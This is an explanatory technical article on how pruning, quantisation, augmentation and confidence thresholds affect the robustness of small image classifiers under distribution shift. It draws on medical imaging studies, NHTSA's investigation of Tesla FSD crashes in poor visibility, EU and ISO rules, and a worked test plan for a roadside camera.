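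Pruning could harm robustness to noise more than robustness to fog or brightness changes, because a pruned kernel averages fewer pixels. A kernel that averages nine pixels with weights of 1/9 reduces the variance of pixel noise to a ninth. If pruning leaves three weights of 1/3, the kernel still measures average brightness, but the remaining noise has three times the variance it had before pruning. Fog and brightness changes affect neighbouring pixels together, so averaging fewer of them makes little difference.

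Hooker and colleagues also report that 90% pruning lowered accuracy by 60% on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 had already misclassified. This is a relative drop, from 0.89% to 0.36%, and amounts to only about 40 images.

Liebenwein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with several networks and both kinds of pruning. They define prune potential as the largest share of weights a developer can remove without losing accuracy on a given test. This share was often much smaller on noisy or corrupted images than on clean ones. They advise against pruning when unexpected shifts may occur, and recommend augmentation during retraining when the shifts are known.

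### Pruned networks that became more robust

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) found that some pruned networks were more robust than the originals. They applied six pruning methods to five VGG- and ResNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, removed 50% to 95% of the weights, and trained each combination five times.

| Kind of pruning | Procedure | Effect on corrupted accuracy |
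|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Remove small weights during or after training, then continue training | Lower, especially with heavy pruning |
| Rewinding | Train, remove small weights, return the learning rate (and in one version the weights) to an early stage, and train again | Moderately higher |
| At initialisation | Keep the random starting weights and learn only which of them to remove | Often much higher |

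Rewinding also slightly improved clean accuracy. Pruning at initialisation sometimes lowered clean accuracy slightly, even where accuracy on corrupted images rose. One version reduces every weight to one of two values. These methods worked best at high sparsity when the starting network was large.

Diffenderfer and colleagues then added striped patterns of different widths to the test images. In an eight-layer CNN with 80% of its weights removed, pruning at initialisation lowered the error for nearly all patterns, by up to 50 points, while traditional pruning raised the error by 10 points for some patterns. They say it remains unclear why only certain methods help.

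Retraining accounts for part of the difference in compute, and perhaps in results. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, removing 95% takes about 14 rounds, so rewinding needs about 15 full training runs. When only the learning rate returns to its early value, the weights have had far more training than those of the unpruned network. This extra training can't explain all of the improvement in robustness, because robustness also improved in the version that resets the weights too, which removes that advantage.

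*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) looked for the cause by studying the same kinds of pruned networks, trained without augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. Some had effective robustness, meaning they were more accurate on shifted data than expected from their clean accuracy. In networks trained without augmentation, effective robustness appeared mostly on noise and other fine-grained corruptions, and was greater in designs without ResNet-style shortcut connections. The designs differed less when trained with augmentation.

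They measured frequency sensitivity by gradually replacing the strengths of an image's broad patterns with those from another image, while keeping the patterns' positions. A sensitive network's predictions fluctuate more during this replacement. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy under distribution shift each measurement accounted for among networks trained without augmentation.

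| Pruning | Test images | Clean accuracy | Frequency sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At initialisation | Brightness | 97% | 88% |
| At initialisation | Gaussian noise | 47% | 47% |
| Traditional | Brightness | 96% | 70% |
| Traditional | Gaussian noise | 16% | 9% |

Frequency sensitivity therefore explained robustness no better than clean accuracy did. For networks pruned at initialisation, higher clean accuracy was correlated with lower accuracy on Gaussian noise. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational and that no single measurement explained robustness in every setting. Frequency sensitivity explained robustness better in a family of very large networks trained on far more data, but that result provides little evidence about pruned CNNs.

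### Why the studies disagree

Differences in pruning method explain much of the apparent conflict. Hooker and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning, which also lowered robustness when Diffenderfer and colleagues used it. But rewinding also removes the smallest weights, so the noise-averaging calculation can't be the whole explanation, and what happens after pruning must matter too.

Most of the damage from pruning appears at high sparsity. Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 3.4 points on Gaussian noise at 70% pruning and 12.6 points at 90%.

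The starting network and the task also differ. A ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed has about 2.6 million left, or two per ImageNet training image. Diffenderfer and colleagues' best single network was a wide ResNet with about 45 million weights before pruning. With 96% of those removed, it still had about 36 weights per CIFAR-10 training image, and it had only ten classes to learn. Hooker and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since at most two of the ten classes changed significantly at any level of pruning.

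Augmentation is a fourth possible reason. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, with AugMix and DeepAugment, magnitude pruning and Hydra each kept most of ResNet-18's robustness at 90% sparsity. Nobody has varied all four factors in one experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Compressing MobileNetV2

In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested MobileNetV2 and two large networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained versions on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then applied 15 combinations of pruning, 8-bit quantisation and clustering, which makes groups of weights share one value. Pruning removed half the weights.

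Their mCE divides each network's errors by those of the same network before compression, so the original always scores 100. They list individual results for MobileNetV2 only where it had the best or worst value in the study:

| Dataset | Compression of MobileNetV2 | Clean accuracy | mCE | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90% | 100 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 88.9% | 105.1 | 1.62 |
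| CIFAR-10 | Pruning, quantisation-aware training, 8-bit | 94.3% | 78.3 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 72% | 100 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pruning | 71.3% | 99.9 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | Quantisation-aware training, 8-bit | 54.7% | 130.1 | 4.0 |

The best version shrinks the network from 13 MB to about 2.4 MB and makes 22% fewer errors on corrupted images. But compression probably did not cause the improvement. The compressed networks had extra fine-tuning, and the study has no uncompressed network with the same extra training. Clean error also fell by 43%, from 10% to 5.7%, so the network improved proportionally more on clean images than on corrupted ones.

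Rounding the finished networks to 8 bits without further training is a cleaner test. Averaged over all three networks, it lowered clean accuracy from 85.2% to 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.1% to 64.4% on CIFAR-100, and raised the mCE to 105.5 and 109.0 respectively. Quantisation therefore did more harm here than in Hooker and colleagues' results on clean ImageNet.

The poor result for quantisation-aware training on CIFAR-100 may be due to a fault in the conversion. On CIFAR-10, converting networks trained this way to 8 bits lowered average accuracy from 88.3% to 73.5%, but converting networks that had also been pruned lowered it only from 88.3% to 88.2%. Quantisation-aware training is meant to make the conversion nearly lossless, and pruning should not be necessary for that.

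Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness but suits MobileNetV2 less well. They report that another configuration matched or beat every version of MobileNetV2 on all three of accuracy, mCE and compression. However, a compressed MobileNetV2 has the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy in their table, which contradicts that report unless another network tied with it. Their conclusion about small networks needs retesting with equal training for every version.

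### Trained small or compressed to the same size

When choosing a network of a given size, it is useful to compare one that was small from the start with one compressed to that size. Diffenderfer and colleagues' Wide ResNet, trained with AugMix and pruned to about 1.8 million weights, reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Mintun and colleagues' Wide ResNet, also trained with AugMix but built with only 2.2 million parameters, reached 88.9%. The pruned network had far more training, so the 2.3-point difference is an upper estimate of the effect of pruning.

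Hoffmann and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet classes. A ResNet-18 pruned to the size of MobileNetV2 or smaller was more accurate than an unpruned MobileNetV2 or MnasNet, and the advantage was larger on shifted images than on clean ones. Pruning the mobile networks themselves was much less effective. At high sparsity, removing the smallest weights across the whole network often deleted entire layers near its end, so the researchers had to prune every layer by the same proportion.

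Both successes rely on unstructured pruning. A ResNet-18 pruned to 1.1 million weights needs about 4.5 MB to store them and another 1.4 MB to record their positions, which is less than the 9.4 MB of a 100-class MobileNetV2. But a processor without support for sparse weights still does the full ResNet-18 computation, about six times that of MobileNetV2. Structured pruning avoids this problem, but it showed no advantage when Hoffmann and colleagues doubled the parameters of MobileNetV2 and MnasNet and then removed whole kernels to restore the original size. The pruned networks did no better than networks trained at that size from the start.

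## What the evidence means for safety-relevant perception

Once a developer has settled on the size of a network, the remaining choice is often between two trained versions of it. In CIFAR-100 experiments by Chun and colleagues, a network misclassified 16.45% of clean images and 45.11% of corrupted ones. Adding CutMix to the training lowered the error on clean images to 14.23% but raised the error on corrupted images to 49.83%. The network is large, so these figures only illustrate the choice and can't be used to predict how CutMix would affect a MobileNet.

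### A break-even share of corrupted images

Let $p$ be the share of corrupted images among all those the camera will take. The overall errors, in per cent, are

$$E_{\text{baseline}}=16.45(1-p)+45.11p,\qquad E_{\text{CutMix}}=14.23(1-p)+49.83p$$

CutMix lowers the error by 2.22 points on clean images and raises it by 4.72 points on corrupted ones. The two versions are equally good overall when $2.22(1-p)=4.72p$, which gives

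$$p^*=\frac{2.22}{2.22+4.72}\approx 0.32$$

CutMix therefore has the lower overall error only when fewer than about 32% of the images are corrupted. If 1,000 of a camera's 10,000 images are corrupted, the CutMix version makes 1,779 errors in total and the baseline makes 1,932. But on the 1,000 corrupted images, CutMix makes 498 errors and the baseline makes 451. CutMix does worse on corrupted images whatever the value of $p$, because $p$ only determines how often they occur.

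An error on a corrupted image may also do more harm, because a person who might have caught it has trouble seeing too. If such an error does $k$ times as much harm as one on a clean image, the break-even share becomes $2.22/(2.22+4.72k)$. With $k=10$, it falls to 4.5%.

The kind of corruption matters as well as its frequency. Chun and colleagues also trained the network on Gaussian noise, which raised its error on clean images to 19.49%. The last column below shows how common each kind of corruption must be before noise training lowers the overall error.

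| Corrupted images in the mix | Error, baseline | Error, noise training | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 74.62% | 54.63% | 13% |
| Digital | 38.65% | 38.48% | 95% |
| Blur | 46.77% | 48.42% | None |
| Weather | 30.66% | 31.54% | None |
| All 15 corruptions | 45.11% | 42.01% | 50% |

Noise training could help on balance for a camera whose only problem is grain at night, if more than about 13% of its images are grainy. It never does for a camera that is often out of focus. The threshold for real grain is probably higher than 13%, because the test included the same kind of noise as the training.

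### What an average leaves out

A roadside classifier with an error of 2% in clear weather and 60% in fog would have an average error of 2.58% at a site where 1% of images are foggy. Lowering the clear-weather error from 2.0% to 1.4% would improve that average almost as much as eliminating every error in fog. A developer who tunes by the average will usually choose the clear-weather improvement because it is easier to achieve.

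Errors in bad conditions also tend to persist from frame to frame. In a bank of fog, a truck looks equally pale in every frame, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. If misses were independent, a network that missed the truck in 10% of frames would miss it in ten consecutive frames only once in ten billion attempts. Voting over several frames removes isolated errors but gives little protection against persistent ones.

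Averages hide rare classes in the same way they hide rare conditions, and medical images provide a clear example. In *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026) trained three small CNNs, four times each, on public medical datasets, including one of skin lesions and one of colorectal tissue. They then applied artificial corruptions suited to each kind of image, such as air bubbles on a slide or the black corners that a dermatoscope can leave.

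| Network | Parameters | Skin, clean | Skin, all corruptions | Tissue, clean | Tissue, highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.53 million | 74.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 62.8% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 0.73 million | 75.6% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 66.7% |
| ShuffleNetV2-0.5 | 0.35 million | 75.5% | 70.3% | 86.7% | 66.6% |

Accuracy on skin lesions fell by only about five points, but at the highest severity all three CNNs scored below 66.9%. A program that always answered "mole" would score 66.9%, because that is the share of test images showing an ordinary mole, and it would find no cancers.

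Shehu and colleagues report per-class accuracy only for their own network, a transformer with 0.23 million parameters. It classified 74.3% of clean skin images correctly but recognised only 31% of melanomas, the most dangerous class. They improved melanoma recognition without retraining by changing the rule that turns the network's probabilities into an answer. The usual rule picks the class with the highest probability $p_k$. Their balanced rule in effect picks the class with the highest $p_k/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training images. If the network gives "mole" a probability of 0.60 and "melanoma" 0.30, and their shares are 0.67 and 0.11, the ratios are 0.9 and 2.7, so the answer changes from mole to melanoma.

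With the balanced rule, the network recognised 56% of the 223 melanomas, and the number it missed fell from about 155 to 98. It also raised roughly 205 false melanoma alarms, and overall accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A clinic might well accept those false alarms to find 57 more melanomas, but anyone judging by accuracy alone would reject the change. Shehu and colleagues found that all the networks they tested had the same tendency to miss rare classes, so the problem isn't limited to transformers.

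### X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how a network performs at a different hospital, which artificial corruptions can't show. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, they trained a CNN on X-rays from two US hospital systems and tested it on new X-rays from those two and a third. The probability that the CNN gave a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it was 0.931 for the original two systems and 0.815 for the third, where 0.5 is chance.

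About 34% of the X-rays from one of the two original hospitals had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% from the other. Zech and colleagues found that a CNN could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the images alone, and that predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would score about 0.86 on the combined data. The hospital was therefore a powerful shortcut feature, and part of the 0.931 may come from recognizing the hospital rather than signs of pneumonia in the lungs.

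The network, a DenseNet-121, has about 7 million parameters, slightly too many to count as small. But the mechanism does not depend on size, so a smaller network could learn the same shortcut. Because the study used stored images, it measured the classifier's errors and not harm to patients.

### Crashes in poor visibility

Driving is a clearer example of how a classifier's errors combine with other failures. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began evaluating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. FSD steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver has to supervise it. By March 18, 2026, NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

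On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and investigators are also examining six more recent incidents. It was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when glare or dust has degraded its cameras' view and to warn the driver in time, not that the view degrades. In the crashes under review, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

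Better training might help FSD detect a car through dust, but it wouldn't make an alert appear sooner, because a late alert is a failure of the system around perception. In June 2024, Tesla began developing an update to FSD's detection of poor visibility. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

Safeguards that usually fail separately can fail together when the visibility is poor. Suppose perception, the alert and the driver each fail 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would coincide once in a million occasions. Now suppose that fog is present 1% of the time and that each safeguard then fails half the time. Each can still have an overall failure rate of 1%, but all three now coincide on about one occasion in 800:

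$$0.01\times0.5^3=0.00125$$

Tesla's driver monitoring may have a weakness of this kind. It relies mainly on a cabin camera, and Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, the camera monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. A low sun can dazzle the road cameras and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses.

FSD is not a small image classifier. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) describes version 15 as an end-to-end driving model that steers the car and generates a photorealistic overhead view. The crashes involved earlier versions, and NHTSA's documents do not describe how Tesla trained any of them. The crashes are therefore evidence about how a perception system fails under shift, but not about whether dropout or augmentation would have helped.

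In a separate investigation of possible traffic violations, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks whether FSD accurately detects signals, signs and lane markings and whether it responds appropriately. A car that runs a red light may have misread the light, or read it correctly and failed to stop. Only the misreading is a perception error, so incident logs need to record what the network detected as well as what the car did.

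### Why confidence is a weak fallback

Developers often plan for classifier errors by using the network's confidence, which is its highest class probability. If confidence falls below a threshold, the system hands the decision to a person or another sensor, or stops the machine. The dangerous cases are silent errors, in which the network is wrong but its confidence is above the threshold.

Shift can produce silent errors because softmax only compares the classes with one another. It does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training set. Take a classifier with a single feature $x$ that averages +1 for trucks and −1 for cars, with variance 1 and both classes equally common. The correct probability of "truck" for a clean image is

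$$P(\text{truck})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

The classifier gives a typical truck, with $x=1$, an 88% probability of being a truck. If haze lowers the feature by 3, the same truck has $x=-2$, and the classifier labels it "car" with 98% confidence. A system that flags predictions below 90% confidence for help would flag the clear truck but accept the wrong label for the hazy one.

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides the network's scores by a constant $T$ chosen on clean validation images. With $T=1.5$, the confidence in the wrong answer drops from 98% to 93%, still above the threshold. Because $T$ is fixed using clean images, temperature scaling cannot detect that haze has moved the feature.

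In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested temperature scaling and other methods on corrupted images. They used a 20-layer ResNet, which normally has only about 270,000 parameters, for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. With every method, accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruptions became stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but did worse than other methods under shift. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did best overall. An ensemble of five networks with half a million parameters each would still have only 2.5 million parameters, but it would need five times the computation of a single network.

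Later work is somewhat more encouraging. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some newer designs were well calibrated and lost less of their calibration under shift. But the best of them did not use convolution, so the result offers limited reassurance to someone who needs a small CNN.

A remedy for overfitting can also invalidate an existing confidence threshold. For example, a network that exactly learned a label-smoothing target of 0.91 would never reach a threshold of 0.95, so the system would hand over every image. Developers therefore need to choose the threshold again after every change to the training, using realistic shifted images. Chun and colleagues used the best threshold for each remedy when they measured how well confidence separated familiar images from unrelated ones, but nobody can know the best threshold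 for images that have not yet appeared.

Handing cases over to a person also has drawbacks. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images for low quality, partly because some clinics could not darken the room. Refusing a poor image is safer than guessing, but some patients then had to travel to a specialist for an examination they might not have needed.

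An accurate confidence score does little good if the warning comes too late or the driver doesn't notice it. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 75 metres before touching the brake. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between when something obstructs visibility, when the system detects it, when the alert appears and when the driver takes over. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

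### What rules and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifetime. Providers must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

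The article sets no minimum accuracy and names no benchmark, so a provider cannot satisfy it simply by reporting a score on CIFAR-10-C. Article 13 is more specific about shift, requiring the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy and robustness. For a small classifier, a natural way to do this would be to list results by lighting, weather and camera.

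These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as certain uses in employment and education, and the later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act included many medical devices in this second group but left cars mostly to vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly.

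For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is not good enough for the situation. It applies to a working camera whose classifier fails in glare, but not to a camera with a cracked sensor, which falls under another standard. Engineers have to find triggering conditions (circumstances such as glare), reduce the risk from the known ones, and search for hazardous situations that nobody has yet identified. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components, including how to specify, collect and check training data and how to monitor the component after release.

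Both documents describe a process and leave the manufacturer to set the pass mark in its safety argument. High average accuracy would be weak evidence under either, because the manufacturer has to address each known triggering condition. China's approach is more prescriptive. Digital Trends reports that the country's first mandatory standard for highly automated vehicles, due to take effect in July 2027, sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and includes testing by independent organisations.

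### A test plan for a small classifier

Suppose a roadside camera uses a MobileNetV2 to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks and an empty road. The developer wants to know whether to add AugMix to a training recipe that already has crops and flips. The following plan would answer this with moderate effort.

1. Write down the limits of use before training. They should state the lighting, weather, distance and camera models for which the classifier is intended, the most serious kind of error, and how much worse any one condition may become. Here the most serious error is a missed pedestrian, and the limit is two percentage points.
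2. Collect test photographs with the device's own camera and process them with its own decoder and resizing software, since a change of software alone can lower accuracy. Keep all frames from one place and day on the same side of the split between training and test images.
3. Train both versions with the same five random seeds and give each enough epochs. Record training accuracy too, to check for underfitting.
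4. Test the version that will run on the device, after any pruning, quantisation or merging of layers.
5. Report missed pedestrians, false alarms and silent errors for each condition separately, along with the share of images that the system hands over.
6. Add artificial corruptions, including some that look unlike anything AugMix produces.

The number of photographs for each condition limits what the test can prove. If the classifier makes no mistakes in $n$ independent scenes, the 95% upper bound $q$ on its error rate satisfies $(1-q)^n=0.05$, so $q$ is roughly $3/n$. With no mistakes in 300 foggy scenes, the true error rate could still be 1%. Three hundred frames from one foggy morning give much weaker evidence, because most of them show the same few people in the same fog.

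Comparing the two versions on the same photographs makes the test more sensitive. Suppose both versions classify the same 1,000 night photographs, and 90 are ones that only the AugMix version gets right, while 50 are ones that only the basic version gets right. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. If each version classified a different set of 1,000 photographs with an error rate near 30%, the standard error would be about 2.0 points, and the same difference could more easily be due to chance.

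Variation between seeds has to be calculated separately. If AugMix changes the share of missed pedestrians at night by −1, −3, −2, −4 and −5 points in the five pairs of runs, the average change is −3.0 points, with a 95% interval of ±2.0. As a further safeguard, Shehu and colleagues retrained an identical configuration before comparing their networks, saw its accuracy change by 1.05 points, and decided to treat any smaller difference as a tie.

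A results table might then look like this, with invented numbers:

| Condition | Missed pedestrians, basic recipe | With AugMix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3.0% | 3.4% | +0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Night | 14.0% | 11.0% | −3.0 ± 2.0 |
| Dirty lens | 18.0% | 12.0% | −6.0 ± 2.2 |
| Fog | 22.0% | 23.5% | +1.5 ± 2.6 |

AugMix clearly helps at night and with a dirty lens. The result for fog is unresolved because the interval reaches +4.1, above the limit of +2. The developer needs more foggy scenes or more seeds before adopting AugMix for foggy weather. If a miss rate of 22% is unacceptable, neither version should operate in fog, and the system needs another sensor or a way to detect fog that does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

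There is good evidence that artificial corruptions represent field conditions poorly, which is a possible objection to the sixth step. Agnihotri and colleagues found that performance in artificial fog was only weakly correlated with performance in real fog, and Yang and colleagues' large gains on corrupted street scenes mostly disappeared in real weather. Processing can also make carefully designed corruptions less realistic. Shehu and colleagues generated theirs at 128×128 pixels and then shrank the images to 28×28, which may have smoothed away some of the noise.

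This is a strong reason against approving a classifier for doing well on artificial corruptions, but these corruptions are still useful for finding faults. In the benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, a network with 97% accuracy on clean images became almost useless when artificial noise was added. Such a test takes an afternoon, while waiting for every kind of bad weather can take a year. The developer can then photograph the conditions that caused the most trouble and base the approval decision on the classifier's results on those photographs. Developers can also increase the severity of artificial corruptions in steps, which helps them find the point at which the system should hand over control.

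A regulator may later request as much detail as NHTSA did in its letter to Tesla. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For the software that detects poor visibility, it asked how many training, validation and test images show fog, glare or dust, and for the numbers of correct, false and missed alarms. It also asked whether public statements, such as Tesla's claim that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, match the system's capabilities. A developer who has followed the plan above would already have most of the equivalent answers for a roadside camera.

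Testing has to continue after installation, because lenses age, trees grow and software updates change how the camera processes images. The device usually doesn't have the correct labels, so it can't measure its own accuracy. It can record the average brightness and contrast, the frequency of each predicted class and the share of images it hands over. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to inspect the camera. A persistent error may leave all of them unchanged, so the operator should also have people label a random sample of images every month, plus extra images from rare conditions.

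Each record should include the software version and the visibility at the time. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If the roadside camera's monthly sample contains more missed pedestrians than the limit allows, the operator should restrict the camera's use before retraining the network. The retrained network has to pass the same tests, including those for conditions that had caused no trouble before.
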